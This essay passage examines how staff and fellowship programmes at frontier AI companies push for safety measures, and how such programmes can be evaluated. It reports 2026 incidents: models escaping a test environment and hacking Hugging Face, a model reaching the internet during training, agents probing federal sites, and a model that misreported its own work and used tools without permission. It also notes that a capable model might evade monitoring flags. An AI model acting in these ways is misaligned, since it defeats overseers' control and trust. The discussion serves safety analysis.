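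The companies also ran on numerical targets, and ethics staff had few numbers to offer. One intern's team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, and he never saw proof that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams, which could break up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. Another man, who had started the AI ethics work at one company, left after realising that if something went wrong around a launch, he would be the one who had to blow the whistle, and nothing would protect him.

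The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about such teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or ethics team at their own company. Six replies from acquaintances are weak evidence, but they suggest that an ethics team can be well known at conferences while few people at its own company have heard of it.

Neither study can show how often such efforts succeed, because the samples are small, the interviewees chose to take part, and people who had got into serious trouble may have been the least free to talk. Both studies also describe an earlier period in the industry and mostly different risks. Today's insiders have some advantages over the people interviewed. Several leaders of frontier AI companies say publicly that they share the fear of catastrophe, and many insiders are researchers who would be hard to replace.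 But insiders worried about extinction have to rely on simulations and forecasts, whereas someone worried about bias could point to a product that was already treating people unfairly.

Shah's account from late 2025 suggests that the main obstacle remains. He advises people who want a company to adopt a safety measure to think of the company as apathetic rather than hostile. The company does care, he says, but everyone is busy, so a proposal should spell out exactly what to do and why it won't damage anything else the company needs. Shah runs a safety team and may judge his employer kindly. Even so, his description resembles what the ethics staff met years earlier, when colleagues readily agreed with them but then had no time before the launch.

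### When the routes work

What an insider can do depends largely on their role. An engineer who runs a monitoring system can often improve it without senior approval, whereas a researcher on another team must first persuade that engineer. The researcher is better placed to produce evidence, at least if they have access to unreleased models. Almost no insider can stop a product. Several groups at a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, a veto over AI systems that no one could overrule. Frontier AI companies are unlikely to give a new recruit that power, so most insiders have to work through someone else.

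That person is usually a sponsor with more authority. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back an ethics team that was getting in the way of a launch. Another interviewee would find out who had the most influence on a team and make sure that person was there when he presented his results. A sponsor can leave or lose their job in a reorganisation, so it is safer to make the measure part of the company's formal process. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an assessment of every product at the start and had a committee to review the sensitive ones. Even a written policy may not last. Shah says the first version of Anthropic's policy on when to train and release more powerful models contained strong commitments, and later versions weakened the wording. He approves, because he thinks companies should be able to change their minds as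 the research changes. But an insider could spend a year winning a commitment and lose it in the next revision.

Advice is easiest to follow before the work is done. The ethics staff had good experiences when a product team consulted them while the product was still an idea, but teams often came to them after training the model. A late objection to a frontier model may be hopeless. If the problem lies in the pretraining data, fixing it could mean repeating the most expensive part of the training. A crisis plan has to exist even earlier, because nobody will have time to write and test one once the crisis has begun.

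Measures that put little burden on other people are the easiest to get adopted. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay similarly suggested that the ten choose safety measures that also improve the product, for example by catching jailbreaks. This is a good tactic, but an insider who always follows it will never propose anything that hurts the company. Some of the measures that would lower catastrophic risk most, such as delaying a release, are inherently expensive and can't be presented as product improvements.

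Shlegeris thinks that one more safety-minded employee does much less to get safety measures adopted at Anthropic, where many employees would already try, than at a company with very few such staff. Someone working alone has nobody to take over when they go on leave or lose an argument, so a second and third person probably add a great deal. They can also influence whom the company hires next. If this is right, programmes should send people where safety staff are scarce. Yet the fellowship with the clearest record of placing people is at Anthropic, and a company that cares little about safety has little reason to set up a similar one.

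## What employees have changed so far

Most of the public evidence about insiders' influence concerns employees in general. Nobody has traced any of the episodes below to a fellowship, employee programme or secondment, but they suggest what a programme's graduates might achieve.

### Safety frameworks

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for when it may train and release more powerful models. Employees did not have to win over reluctant managers. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI vice-president, has said he co-founded Anthropic to build safer AI. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic's example changed other companies.

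OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) describes how the company would rate each model's risks as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It would release only models rated medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. The chief executive would make these decisions, and the board could overrule them. The team behind the framework had four people, including its head, Aleksander Madry, who hoped that every company would do "some form of this". Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

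Other companies may have followed the example set by one company's insiders, which fits the timing, but governments were also pressing for such policies. OpenAI presented its coming policy in October 2023, in a document written for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The document gave an update on the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other companies had made that July. OpenAI also had a precursor to the policy, a board run jointly with Microsoft that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability and had already reviewed GPT-4. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents the company's framework as progress on its summit promises. Probably employees supplied a workable design, and governments gave the companies a reason and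 a deadline to adopt one.

The frameworks have lasted, but companies have rewritten them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company cut its four levels to two and moved the risk of mass persuasion out of the framework. Under the later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership may reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic has also weakened its wording, a change Shah noted with approval. California and the European Union now require by law some of what these frameworks contain, and companies can't change those requirements themselves. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with those laws.

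OpenAI's framework also helped to justify the company's decision to pause some of its training in August 2026. One of the two reasons OpenAI gave was that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's critical level for hacking, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. A team of four had introduced that category in 2023.

### Two teams that OpenAI disbanded

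OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and board member. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of its existing computing power. By December the team probably had 15 to 20 people, since Madry told Axios that a group of that size would be as large as the Superalignment team.

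OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months and, according to Fortune's sources, never received its promised share of the company's chips. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products".

The failure may have had causes other than indifference to safety. OpenAI also wanted the chips to stay ahead of its rivals and serve a fast-growing number of customers. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and his team very likely lost standing after Altman returned. Still, these were about the best-placed insiders any company has had, and OpenAI had publicly promised them a specific share of its chips. The promise failed partly because outsiders couldn't check how many chips the team received,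 and the company faced no immediate penalty for falling short.

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which Joshua Achiam had led since September 2024. The team's six or seven members moved to other teams, and Achiam became the company's chief futurist. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. There is no public sign that employees fought to keep the team, or that an incident or a government prompted the decision. The team mainly helped staff and the public understand the company's mission, so its end is weak evidence about technical safety work.

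The Preparedness Framework has outlasted both teams. One company's experience can't prove much, but it suggests that insiders may achieve more by asking for a written procedure than by asking for their own team.

### Voice and exit

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of what people can do when an organisation they belong to is going wrong. They can complain from within, which Hirschman called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Being able to leave makes people less inclined to complain, since complaining is hard work, but it makes their complaints more effective.

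A manager facing employees' demands compares the cost of giving in with the cost of doing nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 researchers want a delay that would cost their company $100 million, and that replacing each of them would cost $20 million. If the manager is sure they will all stay, ignoring them costs nothing. If each has a 10 per cent chance of resigning, ignoring them costs an expected $40 million, still less than the delay. Above 25 per cent, giving in is cheaper. The researchers can therefore get their way without leaving, as long as the manager believes that they might leave and that the delay would keep them.

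OpenAI's staff have shown that a threat to leave can be powerful. After the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees sought his reinstatement by signing a letter that said they might move to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. The offer made the threat believable, and Altman was back within days. No group of staff has yet made a comparable threat over safety.

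Resignations can also weaken dissent inside a company. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that those who remain complain less. After Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, he could do the research he wanted but could no longer argue with OpenAI's leaders from the inside. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements made resigning even less effective as a protest, because they kept former employees from explaining why they had left.

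Insiders who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman describes officials in President Johnson's government who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, listening politely but discounting their objections because they were predictable. An insider who objects to every release and clearly will never leave could end up in the same position.

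Job candidates can also use a form of exit, by turning a company down and telling it why. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. If so, candidates have helped spread safety measures across the industry. But Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits.

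### The July 2026 letter

Public complaints by AI company staff used to be small in scale. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter about confidentiality agreements, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill. They wanted companies to stop forbidding staff from criticising them over risks and to support a culture of open criticism. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* links the letter to the controversy over OpenAI dissolving its safety team.

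Two years later, *Pacing the Frontier* had roughly ninety times as many signatories. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They argued that the companies could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thinks the careful wording helped because people could sign without believing it was time to slow down or endorsing any particular view of the dangers.

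A copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier* from 28 July, the day the letter appeared, has 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous, and the total reached 1,224 the next day. A count quoted by thezvi finds 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8 per cent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3 per cent) and 199 at Google, including DeepMind (1.9 per cent). The percentages are based on LinkedIn's staff figures. Some of Anthropic's signatories may be former fellows, since the company has hired dozens of them, but nobody has published a count.

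Many of the letter's signers were senior leaders, including Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

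Anthropic employees who signed the letter were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, not rebelling against management. The company had already written in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development, as Felstead (2026) recounts in Lawfare. Almost a quarter of the signatures at launch were anonymous, which suggests that people elsewhere saw more risk in signing. Employees at Google and OpenAI had taken a harder line earlier in the year, when hundreds signed a letter urging limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that both companies were then reportedly negotiating to take up an arrangement with the US military that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI went on to sign an agreement despite the employees' letter.

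The July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, also helps to explain why so many people signed the July letter. OpenAI had disclosed the incident about a week before the letter. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports one researcher's guess that many people felt a general unease with many causes. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party's support, rather than a pause itself.

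The signatories have got only part of what they wanted from Washington. The White House later brokered an Accord on Super Intelligence, under which OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Neither measure creates the international programme they wanted, which would build tools for pacing AI. The letter may have mattered more as a signal. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Employees who privately favour a slowdown are more likely to say so once they learn that hundreds of colleagues, and the chief scientist, might agree.

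### Calls for a pause

Employees began asking for more after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September. In Hirschman's terms, his exit had made it easier for those who stayed to use voice. "Jacob took the group chat public," one of his colleagues wrote, according to the New York Times report in The Irish Times. Six people told the New York Times that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. Others spoke publicly. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

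The executives responded within days. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

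This was less than the employees had asked for, since Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. But it went further than the July letter, whose signatories had asked only for the means to slow down. Amodei now said that companies must do so.

The table lists what OpenAI and Anthropic did from August to November, and the main reasons they gave.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | The reasons it gave |
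|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold | The July incident; Astra's possible hacking ability |
| 12 September | Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators and called for slower progress | AI's growing role in building AI; the July incident |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training had gained limited internet access on 20 September |
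| 28 September | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own alignment tests |
| 16 November | OpenAI signed up four outside assessors | The value of independent scrutiny; the White House accord |
| 18 November | OpenAI described new reviews and safeguards | Rapidly growing capabilities; the July incident |

### What the 2026 reforms changed

OpenAI's August reforms gave some employees a new power to stop training runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes monitoring tools designed to alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity in a training run or test. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the work immediately. Employees on these teams no longer have to persuade a vice-president to stop a run, because the burden is now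 on whoever wants it to continue, at least for the kinds of behaviour the tools can detect.

Any OpenAI employee can now report a suspected incident to the company's safety and alignment teams, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. The company promises to publicly disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complicated cases can take longer, especially those involving other organisations. The people who sort the reports work for OpenAI, so the process depends on their willingness to classify a report as an incident.

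During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in principle, saying that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

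By November OpenAI had a more definite procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage, because a review that covered only releases would miss the risks of internal use. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment, and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

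OpenAI still reviews its own decisions, which "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The wording doesn't specify how often this happens. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. They have been public for less than three weeks, so it is too early to tell whether OpenAI will keep them in a close race with a competitor.

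Altman's promise to give assessors employee-like access already looks weaker than it did in September. thezvi argues that the terms OpenAI gave its four assessors fall short of that promise, and notes that the company cited the White House accord instead of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls this a first phase, so the company may still provide the promised access.

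### Staff pressure or model incidents

No company in the table gives staff pressure as a reason. Pressure may still have played a part, since admitting it would encourage employees to try again. But in several cases the timing supports the companies' explanations.

OpenAI's September pause in training looks more like an attempt to fix a particular failure than a concession to staff who wanted a general slowdown. Employees had been calling for a pause since at least 8 September, but OpenAI did not stop until after one of its models had got onto the internet on the 20th. The model was still in training and got out through a flaw in the network's configuration, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. The escape may not have been the only cause. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the decision came hours after the company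 disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, at a time when lawmakers and technology experts were pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and the pause lasted 11 days.

Employees' role in the August pause is less clear, because the pause followed both the July incident and the July letter. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also been meeting to discuss what to do. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom connects the pause with how OpenAI's researchers would have reacted without one. This is an outsider's judgement, but it fits Hirschman's account, which predicts that a company whose researchers could easily find other jobs has to consider who might leave, even if nobody has threatened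 to.

Staff pressure probably had its greatest effect on what the executives said in September. Altman spoke to his employees no more than three days after Coxon's resignation, and Amodei's essay appeared the next day or soon after. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists resignations and former researchers' warnings, alongside the security incidents, as background to OpenAI's more cautious tone. But both men had said similar things in July, before most of the public protest. Employees may have hastened and strengthened the September statements, but they did not have to change either man's mind.

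Governments played a larger part in the November reforms. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI the same week OpenAI announced its outside assessors. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI would have had reason to publish its safeguards that week even if its staff had been satisfied.

According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that it had decided this independently of any safety incidents. Staff pressure could be part of the explanation, since Anthropic had the largest share of signatories in July. Amodei may also have wanted to show that he meant what he had written. Anthropic's position against its competitors may have made the delay easier, since thezvi had argued in late September that its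 lead was big enough for it to hold back new models for a while.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that employees changed a specific decision. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held the model back because of concerns its researchers raised. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi), they had found that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off to CBS News between keeping a model within its authority and keeping it from giving up too easily.

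These researchers had test results, a senior colleague responsible for acting on them, and a standard the model could fail, so they did not need a petition or a threat to resign. Saying no was also easier because the incidents had put the company under scrutiny, its executives were due at the White House the next day, and a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. The company planned to train the same underlying model further, so the researchers had won a delay and another attempt at the training.

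## How to tell whether a programme works

If one of the researchers whose tests delayed GPT-6.1 Astra had come through a fellowship, the programme could fairly report that it had trained someone OpenAI then hired. It could claim some credit for the delay only if OpenAI would have released the model on schedule without the fellowship, and it would still have to ask whether the delay made a catastrophe less likely.

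### Five levels of result

The example of the hypothetical engineer who set up a rota for reading her company's monitoring flags shows the levels at which a programme can measure its results.

| Level of result | In the engineer's case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| People trained | She finishes the programme | Attendance records |
| People placed or retained | She still works at the company a year later | Her public career profile |
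| Safety initiatives adopted | The company starts the rota | The sponsor's confirmation |
| Initiatives that survive and work | Staff still read the flags and act on them | Company records and a test |
| Catastrophic risk reduced | The rota stops an agent that would have done enormous harm | No direct way |

Training and placement are easy to count because the programme has a list of names and most careers are public. Adoption and survival are harder to measure because they happen inside a company that may not let outsiders look. Nobody can directly observe a fall in catastrophic risk, because the catastrophe has not happened and so has no measured frequency. If a programme cut the risk by a tenth, the following years would most likely look the same as if it had done nothing. An evaluator can only reason about how a catastrophe might unfold and whether the programme would interrupt it.

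Programmes tend to set targets for things that are easy to count. BASE (Black in AI Safety and Ethics) published its targets before its first fellowship, which stops an organiser from picking the most flattering measure afterwards. It wanted at least 80 per cent of fellows to complete the programme, 70 per cent to finish a mentored project, and 60 per cent to move on to a further opportunity. These opportunities include jobs, internships and other fellowships, such as MATS. If every programme counts entry to the next one as a success, the same person can be counted several times before doing any safety work.

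### Additionality

For a result that people either reach or don't, the formula for a programme's additionality is:

additional people = participants × (share reaching the outcome with the programme − share reaching it without)

In a hypothetical fellowship of 30 people, AI companies hire 12 fellows but would have hired 8 of them anyway, so the programme added 4 people to the companies. If 2 of those 4 left independent safety organisations to take the jobs, the field gained only 2 people, and the loss to those organisations may itself be an objection to the programme.

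The same question applies to the job as well as the person. If a company would have filled its four safety posts with four other researchers worried about safety, the programme has not increased the number of insiders, and it contributes only what its fellows do better than the runners-up would have done. An evaluator could ask the hiring manager, at the time of the hire, who came second and what the company would have done if the fellow had not applied.

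If a fellow joins a company in January but would otherwise have joined the following January, the programme has added a year of work rather than a whole career. A survey that June would count the fellow as one additional person, but a survey two years later would count none. Reporting results at two dates gives readers a better idea of whether a programme has added people or only brought them in sooner.

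The share without the programme is the hard part of the formula, since nobody can watch the same 30 people skip the fellowship.

### Why success rates mislead

Most published success rates give only the share of participants who succeeded. Anthropic and LASR Labs, for example, report the shares who got job offers or careers in the field, but not how the same people would have done without the programme. Competitive programmes choose applicants who already have the skills and motivation to succeed, and this selection bias can make a programme that teaches nothing look excellent.

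Changes in selection can also make a programme seem to improve. *AI Technicians* (2025) describes a full-time course with 15 to 25 learners a year. Scores rose over four years, and the latest group had the highest median and the narrowest spread. The organisers credit both improvements to the course and changes in how they selected trainees, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

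Large public schemes have the same problem. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) finds that employer-led training, especially apprenticeships, is most strongly associated with good outcomes, but warns that self-selection makes the success rates hard to interpret and calls for experiments. A company fellowship resembles an apprenticeship, so the association is encouraging. But employers also choose apprentices they would like to keep, which would produce the same pattern even if the training added little.

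A single percentage from a survey doesn't show how much uncertainty non-response adds. In the survey of early MATS alumni described above, fewer than half of the roughly 157 alumni replied. Of those who did, 78 per cent, or about 56 people, were working on alignment or control. The share among all alumni would be 36 per cent if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, and 90 per cent if all of them were, though neither extreme is likely.

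Asking alumni how much the programme helped doesn't establish its effect, because they don't know what would have happened without it. MATS describes the credit alumni gave it in its 2025 survey as their subjective view, not a controlled estimate. ARENA, which trains people for technical AI safety work, reports that participants in its sixth programme became more confident that such work was right for them, with the average rising from 7.7 to 8.4 out of 10. ARENA measured this before and after the programme, but people often feel better about something when they have just spent weeks on it with friendly colleagues. Four participants had confirmed offers at the end, though the report's wording leaves open whether some of these were to continue work they were already doing.

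People can like a programme that doesn't work. The organisers of an advice service for farmers reported on NextBillion that they had run a randomised trial of the service and surveyed farmers about it. More farmers were "promoters" than "detractors", but the trial showed that the service had failed in its main aim of teaching them better farming practices. BASE plans to use the same kind of promoter score. It is useful to know whether fellows liked the fellowship, but the score will reveal little about whether the fellowship changed what they can do.

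### Judging a safety initiative

A programme could report that 20 of its 25 fellows got a safety initiative adopted, but those initiatives might be reading groups, mailing lists and a page of principles. The company would have given up nothing and probably would not have changed. Counting adoptions also affects what fellows attempt, because a coach with a target to meet has a reason to steer them away from proposals a manager might refuse.

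An initiative can be useful even if it takes few of the company's resources. Shlegeris's ten people at a careless company would have to rely almost entirely on such measures. The engineer's rota takes little time but has changed what an agent is allowed to do, whereas a mailing list might take nearly as much time without leading to any decisions. The programme should therefore record both what the company now does differently and what it gave up in staff hours, computing power or days of delay.

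The record should start with a written baseline. Without the engineer's early count of unopened flags, nobody could have shown that the rota improved anything. The baseline should also say whether, according to the sponsor, the company already plans something similar, and for when. In the engineer's case, this came out only at the end.

The fellow, the coach and the sponsor all want the initiative to be judged a success, so someone else should judge it. Ideally the judge would rate initiatives from both fellows and other employees without knowing whose they were. This would also show whether fellows choose better initiatives than their colleagues. Confidentiality is the main obstacle. The company would have to clear the judge to see confidential work or approve a written description, and it might approve only descriptions that make it look good.

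The judge should check again after 12 months. Six months is long enough to show that the rota was more than a trial, but the same manager, budget and model may still be in place. After a year at a frontier company, some of these will probably have changed. If the rota has continued after its sponsor left, that is strong evidence that it no longer depends on one person's goodwill. If the sponsor is still there, the judge can check whether the rota appears in a written procedure or somebody's job description.

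A programme can continue without working. Staff on the rota could open every flag within a day and ignore its contents. To test this, the security team could plant ten harmless imitations of suspicious behaviour and count how many lead someone to act. This would show whether the rota can do the job it was designed for, but it would not measure the reduction in catastrophic risk, because a capable model might avoid triggering a flag.

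### Finding a fair comparison

A lottery gives the clearest estimate of what would have happened without the programme. Organisers can still admit the outstanding applicants and turn down the unsuitable ones, then draw lots among those they can barely tell apart. Since chance alone decides which lottery entrants get in, later differences between those admitted and those turned away come either from the programme or from luck, and organisers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference luck alone would produce.

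Organisers often feel that this means giving up good people, but they may overrate their ability to spot them. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* examines admissions to its AI alignment course. Reviewers had rated 20 per cent of the participants who proved strong as "neutral", compared with 25 per cent of all participants. The ratings therefore did little to distinguish strong participants from the rest, and a spot check suggested that BlueDot had probably rejected some good applicants too.

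The lottery measures the programme's effect on borderline applicants, which may differ from its effect on the strongest ones. If three fellows in a cohort do most of the good, an estimate based on borderline applicants could miss most of the programme's value. But the strongest applicants are also the most likely to have found a job without help. For a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places, borderline applicants are the right group to study.

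An organiser who is unwilling to admit people by lottery can compare applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. If the cutoff is 70 points, someone who scored 71 probably differs little from someone who scored 69, except that one got in. This design, called regression discontinuity, can use old records and denies nobody a place they would otherwise have had. Past applicants should still have a say in how organisers use their data.

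MATS has some of what such a study needs. For one of its research tracks in summer 2026, it combined scores for research skill (half the total), technical execution (35 per cent) and soft skills (15 per cent), and mentors then ranked the top 600 or so applicants. But making that cutoff gave applicants only a chance at a place, so most people on both sides of it never became fellows. The cutoff between the last applicant a mentor accepted and the first one left out would be more useful, but there are about 100 mentors, and each cutoff depends on one mentor's judgement.

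Rejected applicants can also join later. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 per cent of the applicants for one cohort had applied before. During a two-year study, some of the comparison group may go through the programme or a similar one, which would make the programme's effect look smaller than it is.

With staggered starts, everyone gets a place but some begin later, and those waiting serve as the comparison group until they start. This suits employee programmes, because nobody is permanently excluded and a fellow can get a small initiative adopted within a few months. It works badly for measuring hires, which may come long after the second group has started. Colleagues in the two groups may also talk, and if someone still waiting copies a friend's rota, the programme will seem to have achieved less than it did.

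Some evaluators have no applicant records, so they compare participants with similar people outside the programme. Redfield and colleagues (2024) compared early undergraduates in a research programme at two large American universities with closely matched students outside it, across seven cohort years. Participants, particularly women, were more likely to stay in computing, but their grades were not notably different. Matching can make two groups alike in grades and background, but it may miss differences in enthusiasm, which could explain both why a student joined the programme and why she stayed in computing.

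*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026) tries to measure this kind of error by checking non-random estimates of job training's effects against randomised trials. It presents the method as a complement to trials, credible only for programmes similar to those it was checked on, which serve working-age adults with previous jobs. Fellowships for AI researchers are very different, but one finding is still a warning for those that are expanding. The effects of Year Up United, a large training programme, were big and growing in some cities and much smaller in others, so a good result in Berkeley may not carry over to London.

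Case tracing starts with a single change and works backwards to its cause. The evaluator collects dated proposals and messages, interviews the people who made the decision separately, and looks for evidence that would differ if the fellow had played no part. If a rival company with no fellows made the same change in the same month, a new law or a shared incident is the more likely cause. This is the most practical design for a safety initiative at one company, but it can't give an average effect. It also easily turns into a collection of success stories, so the evaluator should choose the cases before knowing how they ended and include fellows whose proposals failed.

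### How many people a study needs

Suppose 20 per cent of comparable people would get a safety job without a programme and 40 per cent would with it. Doubling the rate would be a very good result, but a small study would probably not detect it.

Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that really exists, which they call 80 per cent power. They also accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of people in each is:

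n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (q − p)²

Here p is the share without the programme (0.2), q is the share with it (0.4) and m is the average of the two (0.3). The number 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The first term in the brackets comes to 1.27 and the second to 0.53. Squaring their sum gives about 3.25, and dividing that by 0.04 gives 81.2, so the study needs about 82 people in each group, or 164 in all.

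If a programme doubles the share of people who take safety jobs from 20 to 40 per cent, the expected result with 15 fellows and 15 comparison applicants is six safety jobs against three. A difference that small could easily arise by chance, and the study would have roughly a one in five chance of detecting the effect. A study of that size would be reliable only if the programme raised the rate from 20 per cent to about 70. The result from a single small cohort, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of whether a programme works.

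Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, takes far more people, about 290 in each group. Comparing applicants just above and below the MATS score line would take even more. If only a tenth of those just above the line got places, a fellowship that raised its fellows' chances by 20 percentage points would raise the whole group's by only 2. Detecting that would take about 6,500 people on each side, several times the number who applied.

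Nobody can measure a programme's effect on catastrophic risk by waiting to see whether catastrophes happen. If a programme lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, an evaluator would need about 150,000 years of history with the programme and as many without it to detect the difference.

A programme with cohorts of 15 could pool six of them, or several programmes could agree on the same outcomes and combine their data. The drawback is that the result is an average across programmes that may differ a good deal. Even a single fellowship may have changed its curriculum three times before its sixth cohort ends.

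### What existing evaluations have found

No AI safety research fellowship appears to have published a comparison of its fellows with the applicants it rejected. The nearest evidence comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many AI safety programmes grew out of it.

Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work that benefits animals, ran two randomised trials. In one, it invited 68 of 134 applicants to a careers call of about an hour and told the rest that it couldn't help them. In the other, it offered 161 of 321 applicants an online course of about nine weeks, which 42 of them finished. Six months after people applied, it asked them about their attitudes, plans, actions and expected impact. Those invited to a call did better on several measures. The share who reported a new role that they thought would help them have an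 impact for animals was about ten percentage points higher among them.

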